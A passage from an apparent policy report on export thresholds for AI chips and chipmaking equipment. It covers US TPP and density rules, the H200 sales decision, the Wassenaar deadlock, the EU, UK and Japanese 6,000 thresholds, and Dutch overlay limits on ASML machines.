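| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Weaker |
| Any other combination | | Outside 3A090 |

Officials kept the presumption of refusal for China on chips in the stronger category. A seller of weaker chips could notify the Bureau, wait 25 days, and ship without a licence if officials didn't object.

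The Bureau added a density test to stop buyers from replacing a few strong chips with many smaller ones. If the only test were a TPP of 4,800, a designer could split a chip of that strength into three chips of 1,600 each, and a Chinese buyer would lose little by wiring them together. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 avoids the stronger category only if its logic silicon covers more than about 270 square millimetres (1,600 ÷ 5.92), and avoids both categories only above 500 (1,600 ÷ 3.2). Three chips that avoid both categories therefore need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to match one chip that might use half as much. The workaround is still possible, but the extra silicon makes it much more expensive. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall outside both categories whatever their density, presumably because a buyer would need so many of them.

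The table left a gap that chip designers could easily work out. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside both categories if it has more than 750 square millimetres of logic silicon, which is close to the largest single piece a factory can normally print. A chip with a higher TPP needs a density below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres. Nvidia's H20 fits in the gap, and *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes it as specially designed to meet the US limits. Neither the 2022 test nor the 2023 one measured memory bandwidth, so a designer could give such a chip slow arithmetic and very fast memory.

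The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement beyond China to some 40 countries and to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. For most of the added countries, the Bureau reviewed licence applications with a presumption of approval.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not change the figure of 4,800, which appeared in the 2022 rule and was still in its text of February 2025. In the supercomputer years, by contrast, the American threshold for civilian buyers in China doubled about every 15 months. A possible reason appears in a comment that the Bureau answered in 2023. The comment quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, as saying that staying only a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the times and that the United States needed as large a lead as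 possible. A government with that aim has no reason to raise the threshold as its own chips improve, as it would if it wanted to keep its rival a fixed distance behind.

Officials can schedule threshold increases in advance. The 2025 rule for foundries presumes that an advanced chip is over the threshold unless it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises that limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

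### Chips that makers don't sell for data centres

Entry 3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Without this exemption, more gaming cards would have crossed the lower thresholds of 1,600 and 2,400 each year as consumer chips got faster. A gaming card at or above 4,800 is covered, but its seller can use the same 25-day notification for China.

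A gaming card with a TPP of 4,700 and a density of 10 can go to Shanghai without a 3A090 licence, while a data-centre chip with identical figures needs one. The distinction depends on the maker's intent and advertising, neither of which an inspector can measure. It mainly benefits Nvidia and AMD, which sell gaming cards worldwide.

The exemption is less generous to a Chinese designer that has its chips made in Taiwan. Under the 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau also presumes that designers intend advanced chips for data centres. A designer without the Bureau's approval therefore cannot simply label its chip a gaming product, and the factory has to rely on the transistor count instead. The US government trusts some firms' labels more than others, and a treaty between rivals would have trouble copying that.

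### The H20 and the H200

The H20 was within the published limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration halted its export to China by requiring a licence. Three months later, according to Becher, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. It did not change the thresholds in 3A090 either time.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to a summary published by JD Supra. Both chips are far above the main threshold, and the H200 has more than three times the TPP it specifies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The chips still needed a licence, but officials would now judge applications for China case by case if a chip had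 a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

Officials seem to have set these limits to fit two products, the H200 and the MI325X, which the rule names as examples. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes a second, and the MI325X's TPP as about 20,800 and its bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is therefore about 1% under the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of 54,000, far exceeds both limits.

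Other conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. The total TPP it sends to China must not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product since launch, so if Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. This cap is unusual because it limits one country's purchases relative to another's, which no chip threshold can do. The exporter must also rule out military users and list the remote users it expects in China and other restricted countries. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips, or a sample of them, to check that they perform as described in the application.

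The rule covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's H200s come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so those bound for China must first enter the United States, where the government can collect money on them. On the same day, a 25% tariff took effect on imported chips in two narrow bands. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. The other covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200, which includes the MI325X. Large American data centres, startups, researchers, public agencies and makers of consumer products are exempt, so chips passing through on their way abroad are an obvious target. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* treats the tariff as the price that newly authorised exporters pay. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and taxing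 the chips on the way in may have been the simplest way around that.

The lower edge of the first band, 14,000, is used here to determine who pays a tax. The same figure happened to fall between the lagging state's best chip and the leader's in the three-state example.

By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Nobody has established how many of the chips arrived. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, slightly more than the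 12 billion of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, counting each at the Ascend 950's 8,000.

### The rules in late 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access formally withdrew a January 2025 plan to require licences for the strongest chips worldwide. The Bureau had never enforced that plan. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement now covers the earlier 40 or so countries plus five more, and still applies to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere.

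Most of what is new in the rule concerns who uses a chip. The limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers of a foreign data centre can apply years after a sale, because an owner that later starts renting its chips to such customers needs American permission (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). In the five added countries, companies with American headquarters can receive chips without a licence if they report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). This makes it easier for an American cloud company in Malaysia to get chips than for a Malaysian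 one.

The rule also sorts chip designers by country. A designer without the Bureau's individual approval can qualify for easier treatment at foundries only if its headquarters is in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries. Israel is in none of these groups (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), so Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption.

Congress has been trying to take some of these choices away from the president. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but in 2025 a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House removed it from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The January 2026 rule has a similar condition, that exports must not delay American orders.

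Support for limits on chip exports grew in late 2026, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US authorities were investigating for export violations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of its chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had already spoken of a growing consensus for limits. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills in the final defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

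One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bar would still allow sales of the H200. The bill would also let Congress block individual licences, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a location tracker or some form of inventory monitoring. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia then announced software that reports where its processors are and said it would require some cloud customers abroad to use it. The third bill, the Match Act, deals with allied makers of chip equipment. The administration had given technical advice on the measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher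 China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### What Washington changed instead of the number

In the three-state example, no number could favour State A, so it had to change the form of the rule. American officials mostly did the same. They kept the threshold at 4,800 and changed other parts of the rule, including the exemption for gaming cards, the notification requirement for a band of weaker chips, the window for the H200, and the list of destination and headquarters countries. The comparison is loose because an export threshold imposes no duty on chips that stay in the United States, so officials never had to compare the shares of US and Chinese chips covered.

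Few of these provisions would work in a treaty. Rules based on destination or headquarters would require a rival to accept worse terms. The consumer exemption could carry over, but as written it would not help A in the example, even if all of A's weaker chips were gaming cards, because they have a TPP of 5,000 and the exemption stops at 4,800.

A density clause closed a loophole in the US export rules, but in a treaty it would work against the leader because it would mostly affect the states with the best factories. Suppose a treaty covered chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more and also those above 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A's 300,000 chips with a TPP of 5,000 come from an advanced factory and use 600 square millimetres of silicon each, for a density of 8.3. B's 600,000 chips have the same TPP, but B's older process needs 1,200 square millimetres per chip, so their density is 4.2.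 The clause would raise A's covered share from 75% to 100% and leave B's at 25%.

### Security and sales

The Bureau argues that advanced chips help China's military plan operations, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and run mass surveillance. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. The Bureau answered that this may be true of some systems, but that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help design them, need better chips. The 2023 revision offers some evidence that security was a motive, because it restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and a government that cared only about sales would have left those chips alone.

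The argument that the rules serve American sellers rests on three decisions. Officials exempted gaming cards, opened the Chinese market to the H200 while collecting a quarter of its value, and gave American-headquartered buyers easier terms in Southeast Asia. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, argued that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But American sellers haven't done especially well. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland, although it earned $2.4 billion there from weaker chips in the three months to October 2026.

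Huang mainly argues that the sales serve security, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. When commenters raised a similar worry in 2023, the Bureau replied that it had aimed its controls at key items that China needed but did not make itself. That reply is weaker now that Huawei expects to make accelerators by the million.

Whether Huang is right depends on what limits Huawei. If Huawei lacks customers, every H200 sold in China takes an order from it and slows its progress. If it lacks factory capacity, it will sell all the chips it makes anyway, and the H200s add to China's computing power. Capacity seems the more likely limit for now, because US rules keep Huawei out of the best foreign factories and its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Kessler's argument may be stronger over a longer period, because Chinese developers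 who write their software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to adapt it to Huawei's.

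## The Wassenaar deadlock and the separate lists of the EU, the UK and Japan

The Wassenaar Arrangement was the obvious group to replace the American AI chip rule of October 2022 with a shared one. Three years later, its members still had not agreed on a common threshold for AI chips, while the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan had each written one into their own law. All three chose a TPP of 6,000, a quarter above the American 4,800.

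### How the members decide

Any change to Wassenaar's common list needs the consent of all 42 members, which include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Türkiye, Japan, South Korea, Britain and every EU country except Cyprus. They meet in plenary once a year, and a new technology can take up to three years to reach the list, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Each government then writes the new entry into its own law. The list also matters outside the group, since Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members.

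China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. It applied in the 2000s, but members had doubts about its record on proliferation, the application stalled and Beijing lost interest, according to a June 2026 paper from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control. A Wassenaar threshold for AI chips would therefore have been an agreement on what to sell to others, made without the main state with a lagging chip industry.

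According to SIPRI, the members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, and the fields they discussed include quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). An unsigned, undated paper on a Latvian government site, *Technical Proposals*, gives an idea of what the proposals looked like. Its twenty or so items use Wassenaar's numbering and range from metal powders to quantum computers, with an entry for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The preface presents the items as additions to the EU's own list, so this version may date from after the talks had stalled.

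The common list already had an entry for "neural network integrated circuits". It gives no performance figure, so read literally it would cover a tiny chip that recognises a spoken word as well as an Nvidia H200. *Technical Proposals* marked the entry "Not used since 2025", apparently to retire it, but the European Commission kept it and added a pointer to the new entry for stronger chips.

The members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025. They updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant. The chair named no entry for AI chips. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and the next plenary was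 due that December.

### Russia's veto and the allies' own delays

Most accounts blame Russia for the deadlock. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new entries at Wassenaar and in two other export control groups. The law firm Hogan Lovells dates the blocking from the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the EU's new entries, including the one for AI chips, as items that EU governments supported but could not get through the multilateral groups. It attributes the shift in policy to that obstacle, citing the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. According to CSIS, Russia wants to keep the Arrangement from being turned against it.

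These accounts agree, but they come from governments that wanted the new entries and from analysts and lawyers who follow those governments closely. The chair's statement lists what the members adopted but not what they rejected or who objected. Russia also let some changes through. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists a new method of making alloy powder, ultrasonic atomisation, among the changes that followed the groups' 2024 decisions. Japan's trade ministry, METI, classed the same change as a tightening in its slides on export control amendments, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025). Russia seems to have accepted routine updates, including a small tightening, and blocked the additions that mattered strategically.

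A veto at Wassenaar also can't stop a member from controlling a chip under its own law, as the United States did in October 2022. Britain waited until 2024, Japan probably until 2025, and the EU until November 2025. If a member had proposed an AI chip entry right after the American rule and Russia had not objected, the entry could still have taken three years, CSIS's upper estimate, to reach the common list. That would have been late 2025, about when the EU acted alone, so much of the delay could have happened without Russia.

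European governments had their own reasons to go slowly. CSIS reports that they were wary of joining a new group whose controls might explicitly target China, because Beijing would see this as a provocation and could retaliate through trade and investment. CSIS adds that a wider membership could keep the controls from disproportionately benefiting American firms. American commitment also weakened, although the United States had the most at stake in an AI chip entry. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut its officials' contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI.

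Russia's veto probably explains why no common entry exists, but Wassenaar might not have adopted the American rule even without Russia. The allies could have copied the American test into their own lists but chose a looser one.

### From a link-speed test to a single figure

Britain moved first among the three. The UK Government's *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, from 2024, requires a licence to export chips to any destination if they have a TPP of 6,000 or more and links of 600 gigabytes a second or more. This is the American test of 2022 with a higher TPP threshold, but Washington had dropped the link-speed condition by 2024. Chips with slowed links, such as Nvidia's H800, were outside the British entry, though American rules on resale still applied to them.

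Japan used the same test. METI's slides show its old wording next to the new, and the old entry combined 600 gigabytes a second with a TPP of 6,000. It has the same worked example as the British entry, a chip with two processors that each do 200 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 6,400. The old Japanese entry probably took effect in May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* reported that exporters would need licences for advanced processors from that month, after the United States had raised concerns about Nvidia chips being resold to China.

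The shared wording left room for dispute over how to calculate a chip's TPP. Officials had to take the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation, but AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits. If such a chip does 200 trillion operations a second, its TPP is 1,600 by the length of its inputs, far below the threshold, and 6,400 by the length of its output, above the threshold. The newer definition, which the EU and Japan now use, counts only the inputs to the multiplication.

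In March 2025 the Export Control Joint Unit, Britain's licensing office, announced a change to the entry's technical parameters. Its notice *NTE 2025/06* (2025) described the control as aimed at digital chips "most suitable for AI training" but gave no new figures.

The EU's entry, 3A501.a.16, took effect on 15 November 2025. It covers any chip whose digital processors have a combined TPP of 6,000 or more, regardless of link speed or density. A companion entry covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by shipping a finished server. Japan switched to the same test on 14 February 2026. METI called this a revision of wording, but it extended the controls to fast chips with slow links. The change also appears to have dropped chips that compute with analogue signals, since the new entry refers only to digital processors.

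| List | Date | Chips covered | Exemption for consumer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 3A090 | October 2023 (current form of the test) | TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP with enough density | Yes, below 4,800 |
| UK, PL9013.a.4 | 2024 (parameters due to change in spring 2025) | TPP of 6,000 and links of 600 gigabytes a second | None in the entry |
| Japan, first entry | Probably May 2025 | TPP of 6,000 and links of 600 gigabytes a second | None in the entry |
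| EU, 3A501.a.16 | 15 November 2025 | TPP of 6,000 | None in the entry |
| Japan, revised entry | 14 February 2026 | TPP of 6,000 | None in the entry |

A general note to the EU's electronics category may create another kind of exemption. A component specially designed for other equipment takes that equipment's control status, and the note does not exclude AI chips from this rule. On a literal reading, a processor built for one model of car would need no licence if the car needed none.

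The European and British entries also name no countries. SIPRI regards this as typical of controls agreed in the multilateral regimes, in contrast to the American rule, which sorts destinations into groups. A neutral list is easier for a European government to defend in Beijing. Licensing officers can still approve a shipment to Norway and refuse one to China, so they distinguish between countries in individual decisions, not in the published rule.

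### How the EU agreed without Wassenaar

The EU needed a legal basis for its entry, because under its own law the common list follows internationally agreed controls, and the members of Wassenaar had agreed nothing on AI chips. The European Commission set out a basis in the preamble to the regulation. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission then amended the list to match. In effect, 27 governments made the same promise at the same time and treated it as an international commitment. The Commission numbered the resulting entries in the 500s, which separates them from entries agreed by the multilateral groups.

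Before that, several EU countries had written their own lists. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and notes that their lists could differ in language, legal form and coverage. These differences were a particular problem inside a single market, because a company in a country with a strict list could sell goods to a distributor in a country without one, and the distributor could then export them. According to CSIS, Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the Commission, made this argument for a single list in 2024. A treaty whose parties traded chips freely among themselves would have the same problem if each party kept its own threshold.

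### The example that does not reach 6,000

A technical note to the EU's published entry contains an arithmetical mistake. It lists two speeds at which a chip reaches a TPP of 6,000, 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The first is correct, since 750 × 8 = 6,000, but the second gives 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the American threshold. Somebody apparently copied the American note, raised its 8-bit speed from 600 to 750 and forgot to change the 16-bit speed.

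*Technical Proposals* contains the same mistake and more of the American text. It includes the American density test of October 2023, with its figures of 1,600 and 5.92, and the exemption for chips that makers don't sell for data centres, next to the threshold of 6,000. The copy no longer shows which words the drafters meant to delete, but the EU's entry has neither the density test nor the exemption. The exemption applied only to the density test, so the drafters no longer needed the exemption once they removed the test.

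Japan's officials found at least half of the mistake. The METI slides give the correct speed of 375 trillion operations at 16 bits, but convert it in brackets to 2 × 150 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, which makes 300 trillion. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について」の（別紙１）の修正内容*, a sheet of corrections to the text of November 2025, gives the correct number in brackets, 187.5 trillion.

These traces suggest that the allied drafters began with the US text and changed the number, rather than deciding for themselves how much computing power is dangerous. The published lists include no reason for choosing 6,000.

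The mistake affects at least one product. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, the model before the H100, lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992. The chip is below the threshold under the EU's formula but above it under the example in the note. Customs officers would presumably follow the formula, because the entry states the figure of 6,000. If a treaty contained the same mistake, a government that wanted to inspect a rival's A100s could cite the example, and the rival could cite the formula to refuse.

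### Chips between the two figures

The A100 and the RTX 4090 are among the few well-known chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 6,000. The RTX 4090 is an Nvidia gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, based on the company's published speeds. The American threshold covers both chips, but the European and Japanese entries cover neither, which may be part of the reason for their higher figure. If officials don't want to license gaming cards, a rule with no consumer exemption needs a threshold above the cards on sale, and 6,000 was above the RTX 4090. As gaming cards improve, more of them will cross the threshold unless governments raise it.

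The choice between the two figures hardly affects the newest data-centre chips. Huawei's Ascend 950, at 8,000, is above both, as are the H200 and the Ascend 910C. The choice does affect older chips, because a treaty cannot ignore chips that have already been sold, as an export rule can. A treaty threshold of 6,000 would leave out every A100 in American data centres and every A800, a version with slower links between chips, in Chinese ones.

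China could also use the European figure in negotiations by pointing out that 27 EU countries and Japan, all American partners, have put 6,000 into law. Washington could answer that this is only an export threshold and that few of those countries have accelerators of their own to sell. It would still be awkward for American negotiators to argue that a figure their allies consider strict enough for China is too lax for a treaty with China.

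Dropping the density test makes a bigger difference. The EU and Japan leave out every chip below 6,000, however dense, so their lists still allow the workaround that American officials targeted in 2023, which was to cluster many smaller chips. For now the gap matters little, because American law still applies to Nvidia's chips when foreign owners resell them. It would matter more if a European or Japanese company began to make competitive accelerators without American technology.

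### Proposals to go on without Russia

The phrase "Wassenaar minus one" comes from efforts to find a way to continue without Russia's consent. US and EU officials discussed the idea at the Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. CSIS sets out three versions, each with a serious difficulty.

The first option is to expel Russia. The Arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and a decision to expel would need the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. An attempt might also alienate other members, and the group could lose several states instead of one. CSIS mentions a rare example of exclusion elsewhere, when the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela in 2016.

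The second version is a new group. Many countries refer to Wassenaar's lists in their own laws, so abandoning the Arrangement would disrupt those laws too. European governments also feared that a group of like-minded states would become a group against China. Industry was divided. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 mainly German engineering companies, wanted members to adopt the controls under discussion whatever Russia did. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own system. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed out that small firms struggle with conflicting national rules.

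The third version keeps Wassenaar and lets states with similar controls trade more easily with one another. The United States took this approach on 6 September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception for certain new technologies. An American exporter can ship a listed item without applying for a licence if the destination country has equivalent controls on that item. CSIS counted 24 technologies and eleven eligible countries, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. Eligibility is decided item by item, so a country can qualify for one technology but not another.

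The exception gives allies a reason to copy American controls without a common vote that a single state could block. But the United States alone decides whether another country's control is equivalent. If the partners don't follow, CSIS expects that Washington may return to applying its own law abroad. CSIS lists the main fields of the September rule as quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor design and additive manufacturing, but not AI chips. Equivalence would be hard to judge for AI chips, since the allies' threshold is a quarter higher and lacks the density test. An exception of this kind works best where the partners have adopted the same figures.

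Other governments were adding controls at about the same time. Canada put advanced semiconductors and quantum computing on its control list in June 2024, though CSIS gives no chip threshold for it. The CSIS list of new controls up to October 2024 includes no South Korean measure, although Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In April 2024, Japan's METI proposed cooperation on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are not Wassenaar members.

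### Whether the forum helped anyway

SIPRI's researchers defend the Arrangement. They concede that its members have failed to adopt several major proposals, but argue that it gave governments a place to discuss controls they then adopted nationally or through the EU. They also take the weak support for rival schemes as a sign that the existing groups are useful.

The texts support the first argument fairly well. Britain and Japan used nearly identical wording for their first AI chip entries, including in the worked example. The British list and *Technical Proposals* have matching tables for quantum computers, which start at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and use the same error rates. Governments drafting separately would be very unlikely to produce such close matches or repeat the mistake about 300 trillion operations. Since *Technical Proposals* uses Wassenaar's numbering,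 discussions there are a likely source of the common text. But the allies also talked elsewhere, and the documents do not show where they settled on 6,000.

Britain, Japan and the EU adopted the 6,000 figure, but the United States, which has the leading chip industry, kept a different one. The three also had less to lose from an agreement than the United States and Japan had in their supercomputer talks, because European and Japanese firms sell few accelerators today and an export threshold costs them little. The number of governments that adopted the 6,000 figure is therefore weak evidence that states with large chip industries could agree on a common one.

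SIPRI researchers suggest reviewing China's pending application to join the Arrangement as one way to bring in a state with more at stake, though they consider this highly challenging in the present climate. If China joined under the existing rules, it would have a veto, as Russia does now, and the members could add a chip threshold to the common list only at a figure that Beijing accepted.

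## The Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment

Japan and the EU countries gave up little when they set a threshold for AI chips, because their companies sell few of them. They had more to lose from limits on chipmaking machines. Advanced chip factories depend on equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies, and China is one of those companies' largest markets. The United States wanted both governments to limit those sales, and in 2023 each listed machines that need an export licence.

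### Printing circuits with light

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For a typical layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto the film, and other machines etch away or add material to form the pattern. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines. Its much smaller rivals, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese, as is Tokyo Electron, which makes machines for many of the other steps, including coating, etching and cleaning.

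Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. Older designs use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the best of these, called immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese factories then turned to DUV machines and printed finer patterns by exposing each wafer several times.

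The method is slow and wasteful. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC still uses the method to make Huawei's Ascend 950. The DUV machines that the Netherlands allows to be exported therefore affect both the number and power of the accelerators China can make.

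### Japan's 23 items

Japan's trade ministry, METI, published its list on 23 May 2023, and the controls took effect two months later. Of the 23 items in METI's summary, eleven are machines that deposit material on the wafer, four are for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The controls also cover the software that runs the machines and the technology needed to design or build them. Most of the listed machines are therefore the kinds Tokyo Electron sells, and relatively few are the kinds Nikon sells.

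The ministry named no country, and the licence requirement applies to every destination. It said its aim was to prevent military use in a worsening security environment. It also said it wanted to complement the Wassenaar Arrangement and had taken account of recent controls on chipmaking equipment in "the countries concerned", which is the closest the summary comes to mentioning the United States.

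Officials can still treat destinations differently when they issue licences. Japan does this partly through bulk licences, each of which covers many shipments. METI says that when it revised these licences in 2025, it extended one of them to certain machine tools, but only for shipments to some countries.

The 2025 revision, which took effect on 28 May, also added Japan's first AI chip entry and many more types of equipment. METI's slides list tools that heat a wafer above 1,000 degrees for less than two milliseconds, tools that clean wafers with carbon dioxide under high pressure, and machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less. Officials also widened older entries. One had covered etching machines with a valve that switched gases in under 300 milliseconds and at least 20 separately controlled temperature zones. The ministry raised the switching limit to 500 milliseconds and cut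 the minimum number of zones to ten. The stated reason was that Japan was acting as a "responsible" holder of technology, in cooperation with other countries.

### The overlay threshold

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced her country's controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. The letter, Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), sets out three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, avoiding unwanted long-term dependence on others, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Schreinemacher said that talks with international partners, whom she did not name, had also shown the need for new controls. She preferred a multilateral control and promised to submit proposals to Wassenaar, but she thought consensus unlikely because Russia could block it. Meanwhile, the government would write a national list, which she called "surgical".

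The licence rule, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the official gazette in June and took effect on 1 September. For machines that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, it set two conditions. One concerns resolution, the finest detail that a machine can print, which the rule defines as:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

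Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. It can't exceed 1 in air, so a 193-nanometre machine without water has a resolution of about 48 nanometres at best (0.25 × 193 = 48.25). With water, an immersion machine's lens can reach 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. The rule covers machines with a resolution of 45 nanometres or less, which separates immersion machines from dry ones but not new immersion machines from older ones with the same lens aperture.

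The other condition does that with overlay, which measures how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine has already printed on the wafer. Overlay matters most to a factory that exposes each wafer several times, since it must place every exposure within a few nanometres of the last. The Dutch rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less (smaller is better). ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors met that condition. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i did not, so ASML could ship them without a Dutch licence.

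The cost was small at first. Dutch officials expected 24 licence applications when the rule began and about 20 each year after that. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reported that ASML did not expect the restrictions to change its 2023 sales forecast.

In October 2023 the United States adopted a higher overlay limit of 2.40 nanometres, which also covered ASML's 1970i and 1980i. It could control machines built in Veldhoven because they contain some American parts. ASML then needed American permission to send these older immersion machines to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, although the Dutch government did not require a licence for them.

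In September 2024 The Hague took back the licensing decision by extending its own licence requirement to machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The stated reason in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) is the military use of advanced chips. The change took effect the day after publication, which officials said was meant to spare industry significant disadvantages. That explanation makes sense if ASML was exchanging an American licence for a Dutch one, but it would be odd if the requirement were a new burden. Officials would judge applications case by case, so the measure was "not an export ban", according to Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

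In November 2025 the 1.50 threshold moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list. The band between 1.50 and 2.40 stayed on the Dutch list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025).

| Rule | Overlay covered (nanometres) | ASML immersion machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch list, September 2023 | 1.50 or less | NXT:2000i and later |
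| US rule, October 2023 | 2.40 or less | The same, plus NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| Dutch list, September 2024 | 2.40 or less | The same, plus NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| EU list, November 2025 | 1.50 or less | NXT:2000i and later |
| Dutch list, November 2025 | Above 1.50, up to 2.40 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |

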